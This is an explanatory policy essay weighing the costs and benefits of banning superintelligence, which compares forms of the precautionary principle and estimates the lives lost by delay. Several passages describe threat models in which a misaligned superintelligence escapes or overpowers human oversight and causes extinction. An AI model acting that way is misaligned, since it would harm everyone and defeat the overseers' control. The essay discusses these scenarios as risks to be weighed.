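# Weighing the costs of forgoing superintelligence when its safety cannot be shown

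## The argument against building, and the options it leaves open

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade, according to the preamble of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Some critics argue that people should not build it because nobody can establish that it is safe before it exists, and a mistake could kill everyone. Others answer that abstaining also has downsides. A superintelligence that worked as hoped might cure diseases and speed up science and economic growth, and a country that abstains has no guarantee that its rivals will do the same.

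The definition of superintelligence matters because it determines how much people would give up by not building it. A program that beats everyone at Go does not qualify, because it is superhuman at only one task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not qualify either. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as one system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of top humans. Superintelligence is well beyond that, and Aguirre compares it with companies and nations instead of individuals. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, doubts that a law could draw the line. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, that by roughly 2030 he expects a system that has largely solved mathematics and reasons about law better than anyone, without posing the dangers that worry people, and that a ban could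 easily cover it. This is a real problem for anyone drafting the law, but less of a problem for deciding whether superintelligence, on the demanding definition, is worth building at all.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can show that superintelligence is safe before building it.
2. If it is unsafe, the result may be an irreversible catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control.
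3. Nobody should build a thing that may cause such a catastrophe until someone has shown that it is safe.
4. So nobody should build superintelligence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about AI, and new evidence could in principle change someone's mind about either. Premise 3 is a rule for making decisions, and no discovery about neural networks will confirm or refute it. Two ministers could agree on the probability of catastrophe and on how many lives a benign superintelligence would save, yet disagree about premise 3 without either being wrong about the facts. Premise 3 gives no weight to the benefits lost by not building superintelligence, and the ministers disagree about whether those losses should count.

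Few people state the rule so bluntly, but Jon Wolfsthal, who signed the Statement and has worked at the US National Security Council, comes close. In a comment that Hardin (2026) published for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he wrote that until developers and their funders know that the technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed".

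The best-known defender of premise 1 is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In a 2023 article in Nautilus magazine, he and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt argued that people could control a superintelligence only if they could explain its choices, predict them and verify both, and that they will not be able to. Even if they are right, less follows than one might expect, because people who accept something close to premise 1 have reached quite different conclusions.

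Hunt and Yampolskiy want companies to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also want them to stop, and they also think a proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle. Their illustration, in If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, is the rowhammer attack. By rapidly changing the memory cells on either side of a protected one, a program can alter the protected cell without ever writing to it, although a proof from the circuit diagram would rule that out. But they do not ask for a proof, and their case does not rest on the lack of one. Ball, for his part, uses much the same premise against a ban. Nobody can find out by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, he told Shapira: "You have to actually build the thing to some extent". A ban would leave that research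 to one sanctioned group with a monopoly, which he thinks could be dangerous too. (Yampolskiy's reply to building in order to test, which he gave to the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), is that the system may already be capable of escape by the time anyone tests it.)

Critics also differ on what would count as showing that superintelligence is safe. Hunt and Yampolskiy write that with stakes like these "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence". Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and debated Ball, would use the standard that regulators apply to medicines and aircraft. A company must satisfy independent scientists that its product is "safe enough", by which he means that the benefits outweigh the harms. He takes the nuclear industry as his model. By his account, the law there requires a company to calculate that the risk of a meltdown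 is below one in 10,000 years before it may start construction.

Tegmark's version is easier to defend, but it replaces premise 3 with a different premise. An official now has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms, so the rule can no longer settle the matter before anyone has counted the benefits. And a company can meet a reactor-style threshold only if somebody can calculate the relevant probability.

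### Less dangerous, and known to be less dangerous

Premise 1 concerns what people can demonstrate. It does not imply the much bleaker claim that nothing anyone does will make superintelligence less dangerous. Nobody can demonstrate that a match will light until they strike it, but keeping it dry improves the odds.

Hunt and Yampolskiy disagree on this point. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Hunt rejects probabilistic solutions because, he argues, a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small. He reports that Yampolskiy thinks research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI (one that shares human goals and stays under human direction) from 1 percent to maybe 2 percent. Hunt's own guess was from 1 in a trillion to 2 in a trillion. Both guesses double the chance, but with about eight billion people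 alive, an extra percentage point of survival would save 80 million lives in expectation, while an extra trillionth would save less than a hundredth of one life. Neither man can show that his figure is right. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is what is "good enough".

If the danger cannot be reduced, waiting does not make superintelligence safer, and the choice is between accepting the danger as it stands and never building superintelligence. If people can reduce the danger but cannot show that they have, research and delay still improve safety. Someone who follows premise 3 strictly must ignore that improvement when deciding whether to build, because safety has not been shown either before or after it, while someone who weighs probabilities would count all of it.

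### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The comparison to a match overstates how much we know about superintelligence. People have struck enough matches to know how often dry ones light, but nobody has built a superintelligence.

Decision theorists distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty (often called "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight), she can name the outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them. Under ignorance, she cannot even name all the outcomes. The distinction matters because only some decision rules require probabilities.

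Work in safety engineering comes closest to placing superintelligence on such a scale. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) sort systems into four levels by how far anyone can observe and test them before deciding. At the first level, the system exists and engineers can test it directly. At the second, it exists, but its environment is too open or its behaviour too changeable for exhaustive testing. At the third, nobody has built it yet, but it belongs to a known kind, such as a next-generation design, and licensing authorities routinely approve such systems based on predecessors and mature theory. The fourth level, where they put superintelligence, is for systems that are "unprecedented in kind". Evaluators at that level cannot check the answer or the argument against experience, so they have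 to judge the quality of the reasoning, much as peer reviewers do.

The first level is close to risk. The fourth is uncertainty at best and probably includes some ignorance, since a system that does novel physics could cause harms that nobody has thought of. People still state probabilities. The host of The Great Simplification described Yampolskiy as putting the odds that AI eventually causes human extinction above 99 percent, while Ball says only that he places a lower probability on such dangers. Such wide disagreement among informed people suggests that at least some of these estimates are not well founded.

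For systems at the upper levels, Barrett and colleagues recommend designing decisions to increase understanding, through iterative development or gradual deployment, and so bring the system down to the second level. This is good advice for most technology. For superintelligence, it means building part of the system to learn about the rest, which helps only if the early steps are survivable and resemble the later ones. On a strict reading of Premise 1, nothing learned that way would be enough. That leaves unresolvable uncertainty, which is doubt about safety that no test, proof or study before building would remove.

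### Four options

"Do not build superintelligence" sounds like one instruction, but people use it for several, and they differ in what would bring the abstention to an end. The choices are:

- never, which is forgoing superintelligence for good;
- not until a stated standard holds, however long that takes;
- later, after a delay of a chosen length, whether or not anyone has shown safety by then;
- now, or as soon as someone can.

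Yampolskiy favors the first option. He told The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough: "It has to be a permanent ban." He would have people get the economic and scientific benefits from narrow systems that attack specific problems, such as particular diseases. His 2023 essay with Hunt ended more mildly, calling for a pause and demanding that companies carry the burden of proof. The same essay says that the control problem has no solution. If premise 1 holds in its strict form, no company can ever supply the required proof, so the second option becomes a permanent ban in practice.

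The Statement on Superintelligence is the best-known version of the second option. The institute launched it on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and it has since gathered 71,390 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Neither condition requires proof of safety. Scientists agree on many things they cannot prove, so the first condition could be met even if premise 1 is true. The second is independent of safety, and would keep the prohibition in place even for a perfectly safe superintelligence if the public did not want it. In the institute's own US poll, which Hardin reports, 64 percent of respondents thought that nobody should develop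 superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, a signatory, says in Hardin's release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The blogger thezvi reads it the same way in his title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But the signatories do not all want the same thing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, writes there of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary", which is a reason for never building it. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says humanity may eventually choose to build such systems, but only after it has the scientific understanding and governance capacity to do so safely.

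In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers the third option, which is to choose the date for superintelligence that best serves people now alive. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A person following Bostrom might wait years, but she would stop waiting once she expected further delay to do more harm than good, even if no one had shown that the system was safe.

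Hardly anyone argues for building superintelligence now without qualification, but Ball comes nearest. He thinks people should be free to develop and release new technology as long as they avoid reckless disregard and gross negligence, and that liability law should deal with the harm. When Tegmark asked who would collect damages after human extinction, Ball conceded that liability does not help in that case and that extreme risks are a classic reason for public policy to go further. But he disputes how likely the extreme case is, and he expects a heavy licensing regime to block much progress that nearly everyone would welcome.

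### When the danger is likely, and not merely unproven

Yudkowsky and Soares are the hardest of the four to place. Their treaty proposal, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce in part, would bar states from developing superintelligence "by any means". But Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his forecast applies to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like modern methods" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Their position therefore comes closest to "not until", though they leave the standard for building it rather open.

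Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold premise 3. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that they approve of society taking justified risks, and that demanding mathematical proof would probably not be worthwhile even if someone could provide it. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, not a car with faulty seatbelts. Unlike the numbered argument above, theirs is that if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of knowledge, it will almost certainly kill everyone; nobody should do what will almost certainly kill everyone; so nobody should build it. Almost anybody would accept the second step, whatever they think about burdens of proof, so all of the controversy is about the forecast in the first.

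Barrett and colleagues break that forecast into four claims, all of which must hold: present techniques can reach superintelligence, the resulting system will not be aligned with human survival, it will be able to overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. The forecast's probability is the product of the four claims' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier claims being true. For illustration, if each is 95 percent likely, the forecast is about 81 percent likely; at 70 percent each, it is 24 percent, and at 50 percent each, about 6 percent. (Barrett and colleagues assign no probabilities.) Moderate doubt about each claim therefore produces a great deal of doubt about the forecast. The case for the treaty needs two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. Barrett and colleagues find the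 book's arguments for these far less complete.

Critics have challenged the book's factual claims. The reviewers for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, list three questions they think it leaves open, none of them about who should carry the burden of proof: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

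A reader who sides with the critics may conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent, or that nobody can responsibly estimate it. The cliff comparison then no longer fits, and since Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to accept justified risks, the question becomes whether this one is justified. The reader can still use premise 3 to argue that 6 percent, or an unknown percentage, is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Or she can compare the two ways of being wrong. According to Barrett and colleagues, a nation that goes ahead in error may cause human extinction, while a nation that halts in error gives up medical, scientific and economic benefits and may fall behind any country that did not halt.

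## What would be lost by forgoing superintelligence

If a nation halts work on a superintelligence that would have been safe, the benefits it gives up are what economists call an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A hospital that buys a scanner, for example, goes without the nurses it could have hired with the money. Forgoing superintelligence requires no purchase, but people would still go without whatever a safe one would have given them.

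The loss from forgoing superintelligence is the difference between what it would achieve and what people would achieve without it. If ordinary research is going to cure a disease in 2070 and a superintelligence would cure it in 2040, then forgoing superintelligence would delay the cure by thirty years. Counting everything that superintelligence might achieve therefore overstates the loss.

### Medicine and ageing

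The most detailed forecast comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems, and admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits. The system he calls "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He predicts that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says the list rests on no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

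Amodei's reasoning for the speed-up is more careful than the list. He thinks that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. One of them is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists found the bacterial DNA behind it in the 1980s, without knowing that it was part of an immune system, and about 25 years passed before anyone realized that people could edit genes with it. A tiny number of researchers make such discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the projects start out small and unpromising. He infers that ingenuity is scarcer than money or laboratory time, and that much more of it could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

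He does not predict a hundredfold increase, because thinking is only part of the work. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments can take months and human ones years, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Biological data are also noisy, and the chemistry of the body is so tangled that it is hard to isolate one part. Clinical trials come on top of all this, although Amodei blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and only a large study can detect so small an effect. Regulators move faster when a treatment plainly works, as they did when they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. (He thinks two months would have been enough.)

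In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise expect a century of technological progress in under a decade, but they name drug development as a field where progress would be less explosive. As an example of how institutions add to the delay, they note that a key US meeting on authorizing the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give the public at least 15 days' notice.

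The vaccine precedent does not carry over well to ageing. In a pandemic, enough volunteers catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine works. A drug that slows ageing would take decades to show its effect on survival, however intelligent its designer. Amodei recognises this problem and guesses that the most important missing piece is a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that would show early whether a treatment works. Much of his lifespan forecast depends on finding one.

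Most of the potential medical benefit would come from solving ageing. Bostrom calculates that people would live about 1,400 more years on average if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. In his case where ageing remains unsolved, superintelligence raises the average only from 40 more years to 60.

Cancer is easier to compare with what would happen without superintelligence. Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, so human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, deaths would fall by 78 percent in 75 years and 87 percent in 100, and the 95 percent reduction he hopes for would take nearly 150 years. His forecast for cancer therefore implies more than a century of progress in a decade. But if the current rate continued, a world without superintelligence would still get most of the benefit, roughly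 a lifetime later.

### Science and economic growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could speed up science as a whole by greatly increasing the amount of research effort. Global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, overall research effort would start to grow at a rate closer to that of AI. They expect the largest gains in fields where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in particle physics. Amodei makes the same point about physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do much better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

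Amodei is less sure about the economy than about technology, because intelligence is less effective against corruption and weak institutions than against technical problems. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. That is twice the best precedent he gives, the growth of about 10 percent a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century.

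Amodei says that growth of 20 percent a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 for the region, that rate yields about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, without accounting for population growth. Only the second figure is near China's level, so even the dream scenario needs the whole decade, and Amodei is clear that it will not happen by default.

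### Protection against other dangers

Bostrom points out that people who forgo superintelligence would still face some risk of a disaster that ends civilization, and he expects that risk to rise as other powerful technologies emerge. An aligned superintelligence might counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid wars and warn them about the likely results of large decisions. If it could, the added danger from doing without it counts as part of the loss.

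It is hard to say whether this benefit is positive on balance, let alone how large it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the burst of research that produces new cures would also produce new weapons, and that some of the dangers would arrive before any aligned superintelligence could help with them. If the century from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten years, they point out, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a far riskier course.

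Amodei is optimistic about AI in medicine, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favor peace or democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in powerful AI and use it to set the terms. Whether that would make the world safer depends a good deal on how other countries respond.

### How much of this needs superintelligence

Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI and superintelligence. He would prohibit only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would encourage the rest, which he calls Tool AI. Tool AI includes narrow systems with superhuman skill at one task, and "oracles" that know a great deal and answer questions but do not act on their own. Engineers could also build more capable systems from components that are not close to AGI, and people could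 monitor how those components work together. He adds that today's systems are already very powerful and that people have explored only a small part of what they can do.

The best evidence for his view is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. It is a narrow system, yet it solved an important scientific problem and did much better than decades of physics modeling. But protein folding suited this approach unusually well, because researchers had many known structures to train on and a clear measure of success, which they lack for depression or ageing. Knowing a protein's shape is also only an early step toward a treatment, which somebody still has to test in cells, animals and people.

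People who forgo superintelligence would keep whatever benefits existing AI has delivered, in medicine or in ordinary office work. Those benefits are the minimum they would have, but they cannot establish Aguirre's claim, which is a forecast about much better tools, including many that nobody has built. For the same reason, a disappointing record so far would not refute the claim.

Amodei gives a reason to think tools would fall well short. The AI he has in mind is a virtual biologist, not "merely a tool to analyze data". It would choose the experiments, run them through lab robots or human staff, and invent new methods. Such a system is autonomous, general and highly intelligent, so Aguirre would prohibit it.

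But Amodei's evidence shows that ingenuity is scarce, and a system can have ingenuity without autonomy. In 2007, biologists showed that the DNA behind CRISPR helps bacteria fight off viruses. An oracle that had read all of the biology literature might then have suggested using it to edit genes, and left a human laboratory to try it. The laboratory would have taken longer than Amodei's virtual biologists, because people can supervise only so many projects at once. On this account, narrower systems might still make many of the discoveries, and the main loss would be speed.

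Aguirre acknowledges a weakness in his alternative. Pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the other two, and it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. He suggests that an expert AI system for virology should face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive, and the most useful tools against infectious disease may well be of that kind.

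It is also unclear whether Amodei's forecasts require superintelligence in the demanding sense. Each copy of his powerful AI is only somewhat better than the best humans, although millions of them working together at high speed might qualify. He expects further improvements to matter less than one might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. (A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that he gives no argument for AI progress stopping at about the level of top humans.) If Amodei is right about diminishing returns, a world that stopped at powerful AI would give up rather little medical progress. But it would still face the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his companion essay on the risks, Amodei says that the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him is exactly the one he described in the essay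 on benefits.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from 2025, suggests that even superintelligence might not bring the benefits expected of it. Problems such as poverty and climate change are hard partly because they require many self-interested parties to change their behavior, and even a brilliant plan does not make anyone follow it. The chapter also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which more is always better. A system with every conceivable ability might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. People could build a more limited system sooner, but it might lack the abilities needed to solve the problem.

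The chapter's doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence rest largely on work published by 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. They are also of limited use here, because if nobody can build it, forgoing it would neither lose any benefits nor prevent any deaths. The point about coordination is stronger, but it applies more to climate and war than to medicine, because a patient can take a pill without governments having to agree. Amodei observes that medical inventions, once developed, generally get used.

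Ageing is probably the hardest case for narrower tools. AlphaFold had one well-defined problem to solve, whereas ageing involves many processes in every organ, and nobody has a score that a program could use to measure its progress. Bostrom accepts that specialized AI or ordinary medicine might still achieve a breakthrough, but finds this more plausible if AGI is several decades away. He also doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, since treatments have to pass trials and then reach people worldwide. Superintelligence would face these delays too, because even if it found a treatment for ageing that no narrower tool would find, the treatment would have to go through much the same trials.

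### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. This is background mortality, the rate at which people die of causes unrelated to AI while superintelligence is absent, and it comes to about 62 million deaths a year. A year's delay does not cost all of those lives, because no medicine would prevent every death and the new medicine might not have arrived on time in any case. The expected cost of the delay is

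*D* × *f* × *p*

where *D* is the number of deaths in a year, *f* is the fraction of them that the new medicine would prevent, and *p* is the probability that it would have arrived on time without the delay. If *f* and *p* are both one half, the cost is 62 million × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 15.5 million lives. The two halves are there for illustration, and nobody has measured either of them.

Halving any one factor halves the result, so in that sense they all matter equally. They differ in how far wrong they might be.

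| Change to the example | Expected cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5 million lives |
| Deaths are 5 percent lower or higher | 14.7 to 16.3 million |
| The medicine prevents 10 or 90 percent of deaths | 3.1 to 27.9 million |
| The chance of arriving on time is 5 or 90 percent | 1.6 to 27.9 million |
| Narrower tools would have prevented 90 or 10 percent of the same deaths | 1.6 to 14.0 million |

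The daily death figure gets most of the attention in these arguments but matters least, because people know it fairly well. The probability of arriving on time has the widest range, and the range for the fraction of deaths that the medicine would prevent is nearly as wide. The formula leaves out the consideration in the last row. If Aguirre is right, narrower tools would save most of these people anyway, so their deaths should not be counted as losses from delaying superintelligence.

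A delay that simply moves everything back by a year causes as many extra deaths when trials and distribution are slow as when they are fast. (Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.) Suppose that a medicine prevents 10 percent of deaths in its first year, 20 percent in its second, and so on up to 50 percent in the fifth and every later year. If it starts a year late, the share of deaths it prevents is 10 percentage points lower in each of the first five years. That adds up to 50 percent of one year's deaths, the same loss that a one-year delay would cause if the medicine worked at full strength from the first day.

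The formula counts each life as one, regardless of how long it lasts. Someone saved from cancer by a drug at 70 may die of heart disease at 78, while someone cured of ageing might live for centuries.

The figure of 15.5 million also excludes the people an unsafe system would kill. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.2 percent chance of human extinction amounts to 16 million expected deaths. In this example, a year of delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.2 percentage points. If nobody uses the year to make the system safer, the delay only postpones the risk, and the 15.5 million lives are still lost.

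### Now or never

Forgoing superintelligence means losing those lives every year, but the yearly number should shrink. At a constant 15.5 million a year, the total after 50 years would be 775 million. If ordinary research and narrower tools steadily reduced the yearly loss to zero over the same period, the total would be about half that.

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would achieve in biology what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100 years, which implies that people would eventually make much of the same progress without it. For most of medicine, never building superintelligence would therefore mean a delay of some decades. The people who die in the meantime would still lose those benefits permanently, and so would everyone in the case of anything that people and their tools would never achieve. Nobody knows how much that is, but it might include a cure for ageing.

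Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a false choice, and say the real choice is between rushing ahead, which kills everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly. Some object that people would die because of the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would be true, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people", so a woman with cancer gains nothing from a system that could have cured her if it kills her along with everyone else.

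How much this reduces the loss of life from delay depends on the probability of extinction. For someone who shares their forecast of a 95 percent chance that the system kills everyone, the expected loss falls from 15.5 million lives to about 800,000. For someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, it falls only to about 14 million. That person still has a reason to wait, because a 10 percent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, but only if waiting lowers that chance.

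Their point about the false choice does not depend on the forecast. It is true for humanity, which can wait, but not for a man of 85, for whom a thirty-year delay and a permanent ban have the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares would have him put his hopes in gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI that speeds up research, and, if those come too late, in brain preservation. They argue that a superintelligence that could offer immortality could almost surely restore a properly preserved brain, so he does not have to be alive when it arrives. That at least addresses his problem, but nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and hardly any of the 170,000 people who die each day have arranged to preserve theirs.

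They also object that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. This is fair, but nobody has asked them whether they accept the delay either, and their answer is not obvious. Bostrom thinks that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, but he accepts that an old person who loves a grandchild may prefer to wait.

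## What the precautionary principle recommends

Whether those losses count depends on the decision rule. Premise 3, that nobody should build something that may cause a catastrophe until it has been shown to be safe, leaves them out. It is a version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will come. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces the family to West Germany in the 1970s, where officials were dealing with acid rain and a polluted North Sea, and counts more than twenty definitions. Supporters often point to asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved a link with lung disease, and by the time the link was proved, it was often too late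 to prevent severe damage.

Turner and Hartzell (2004) report in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the principle. A harm condition names the damage to avoid, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence of that damage people need, and a remedy states what they should do once they have it. For superintelligence, the harm is catastrophe and the remedy under discussion is a ban. Most of the disagreement is about the knowledge condition and whether it matters what people would lose under a ban.

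### Three forms of the principle

Governments adopted the mildest form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this form, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government that followed this rule could not refuse to regulate superintelligence merely because nobody had proved it dangerous.

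That is a modest demand. Turner and Hartzell point out that a person who takes no precautions still complies if she does not give uncertainty as her reason. A company that skipped its safety tests because a rival was ahead would therefore comply. Kaivanto takes the principle's term "cost-effective" to mean measures whose benefits exceed their costs, so the losses from a precaution count too. On that reading, a ban on superintelligence qualifies only if the danger it averts outweighs the cures and growth it delays.

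The burden-of-proof form of the principle is more demanding. A group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists wrote the best-known version, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Who carries the burden matters a great deal for superintelligence, because if nobody can prove safety or danger in advance, companies may build it only if the burden falls on their critics.

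The Wingspread Statement does not specify how much proof is enough. Kaivanto quotes a stricter wording from 2002, under which an activity stays prohibited until scientific evidence "shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this wording requires certainty, which is a higher standard than American criminal courts use. Kaivanto puts their standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", at more than 99 percent but less than 100. Even that would be rather lax here, since it could allow a chance of human extinction just under 1 percent. Given premise 1, the strict standard amounts to a permanent ban.

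The most extreme form of the principle requires people to avoid catastrophe no matter what they give up. Manson calls one version of it the catastrophe principle, which applies whenever a catastrophe could happen for all anyone knows. Safety research can make a catastrophe less likely but can hardly rule it out, so it cannot satisfy this rule even in principle. Anyone who accepts the rule must therefore forgo superintelligence, even if a safe one would cure every disease.

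### How regulators approve medicines

Defenders of the burden-of-proof form often compare it with the approval of medicines, as Tegmark does. Before a new drug can be sold, its manufacturer has to test it and prove to the regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks for the people who will take it. The drug does not have to be harmless. Many chemotherapy drugs damage healthy tissue and occasionally kill the patient. Regulators approve them because untreated cancer is worse, but would reject the same drugs as treatments for headaches.

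Unlike premise 3, the medical standard takes into account what patients lose by going without treatment. A developer held to that standard could argue that superintelligence would prevent millions of deaths, and the regulator would have to consider that argument.

The comparison with medicine is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but they would still have trouble finding the evidence. Drug companies usually get theirs by testing a compound on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds, then on thousands, so that a bad drug harms a small number of people who agreed to the risk. If problems appear later, the regulator can withdraw the drug. A developer cannot use a small trial to test whether a superintelligence would cause human extinction, and no regulator could withdraw one that had already escaped human control.

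In medicine, too, demanding proof can lead to deaths. Lengthy testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones, a problem known as drug lag. Sunstein (2002) asks in *The Paralyzing Principle* whether the precautionary policy is to require extensive testing or to do the opposite.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein, a legal scholar, does not object to the Rio version of the principle, but he argues that the strong forms give no guidance because a rule against any activity that might do serious harm forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a country that bans nuclear power to prevent accidents will probably burn more coal, which has its own dangers.

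He describes several ways a precaution can do harm, and a ban on superintelligence could do harm in all of them. People would lose benefits, including the 15.5 million lives a year in the earlier example. The ban might also increase other dangers. A secret project might be more reckless than the public one it replaced, and nobody would have an aligned superintelligence to help contain an engineered pandemic.

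The expense of a precaution can also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs. A proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually, while spending that much could have caused as many as 30 deaths. If a ban on superintelligence left the world $1 trillion a year poorer, the same estimates would imply about 143,000, 67,000 or 20,000 extra deaths a year. The $1 trillion figure is only an illustration, the estimates are more than twenty years old, and Sunstein says that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths. Even the highest figure is far smaller than the number of deaths from missing cures.

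Sunstein thinks that people overlook the harms of forgoing a technology partly because they dislike a loss much more than they like an equal gain. These harms are also harder to trace than deaths caused by a rogue AI system. If a man dies of Alzheimer's disease in 2050 because of a ban on superintelligence, his family will blame the disease rather than the ban.

The objection works well against the Wingspread Statement, which covers any threat to human health. A ban on superintelligence threatens human health, so the Statement supports arguments both for and against the ban. Defenders may reply that precaution applies to new actions and not to leaving things alone. But Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that people can describe the same choice either way, as when they call burning fossil fuels business as usual or a reckless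 experiment on the atmosphere.

Defenders of the ban have a stronger case if they limit the harm condition to catastrophes. Fifteen million deaths a year would be terrible, but they would not end humanity or human control, so they would not make the rule forbid the ban. This argument requires a narrow definition of catastrophe. One author whom Hopster cites includes any outcome in which millions of people could suffer severely, and by that definition the missing cures are a catastrophe too. Defenders therefore need a reason to treat extinction and permanent loss of control as a separate class of harm.

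### When the precaution might cause the catastrophe

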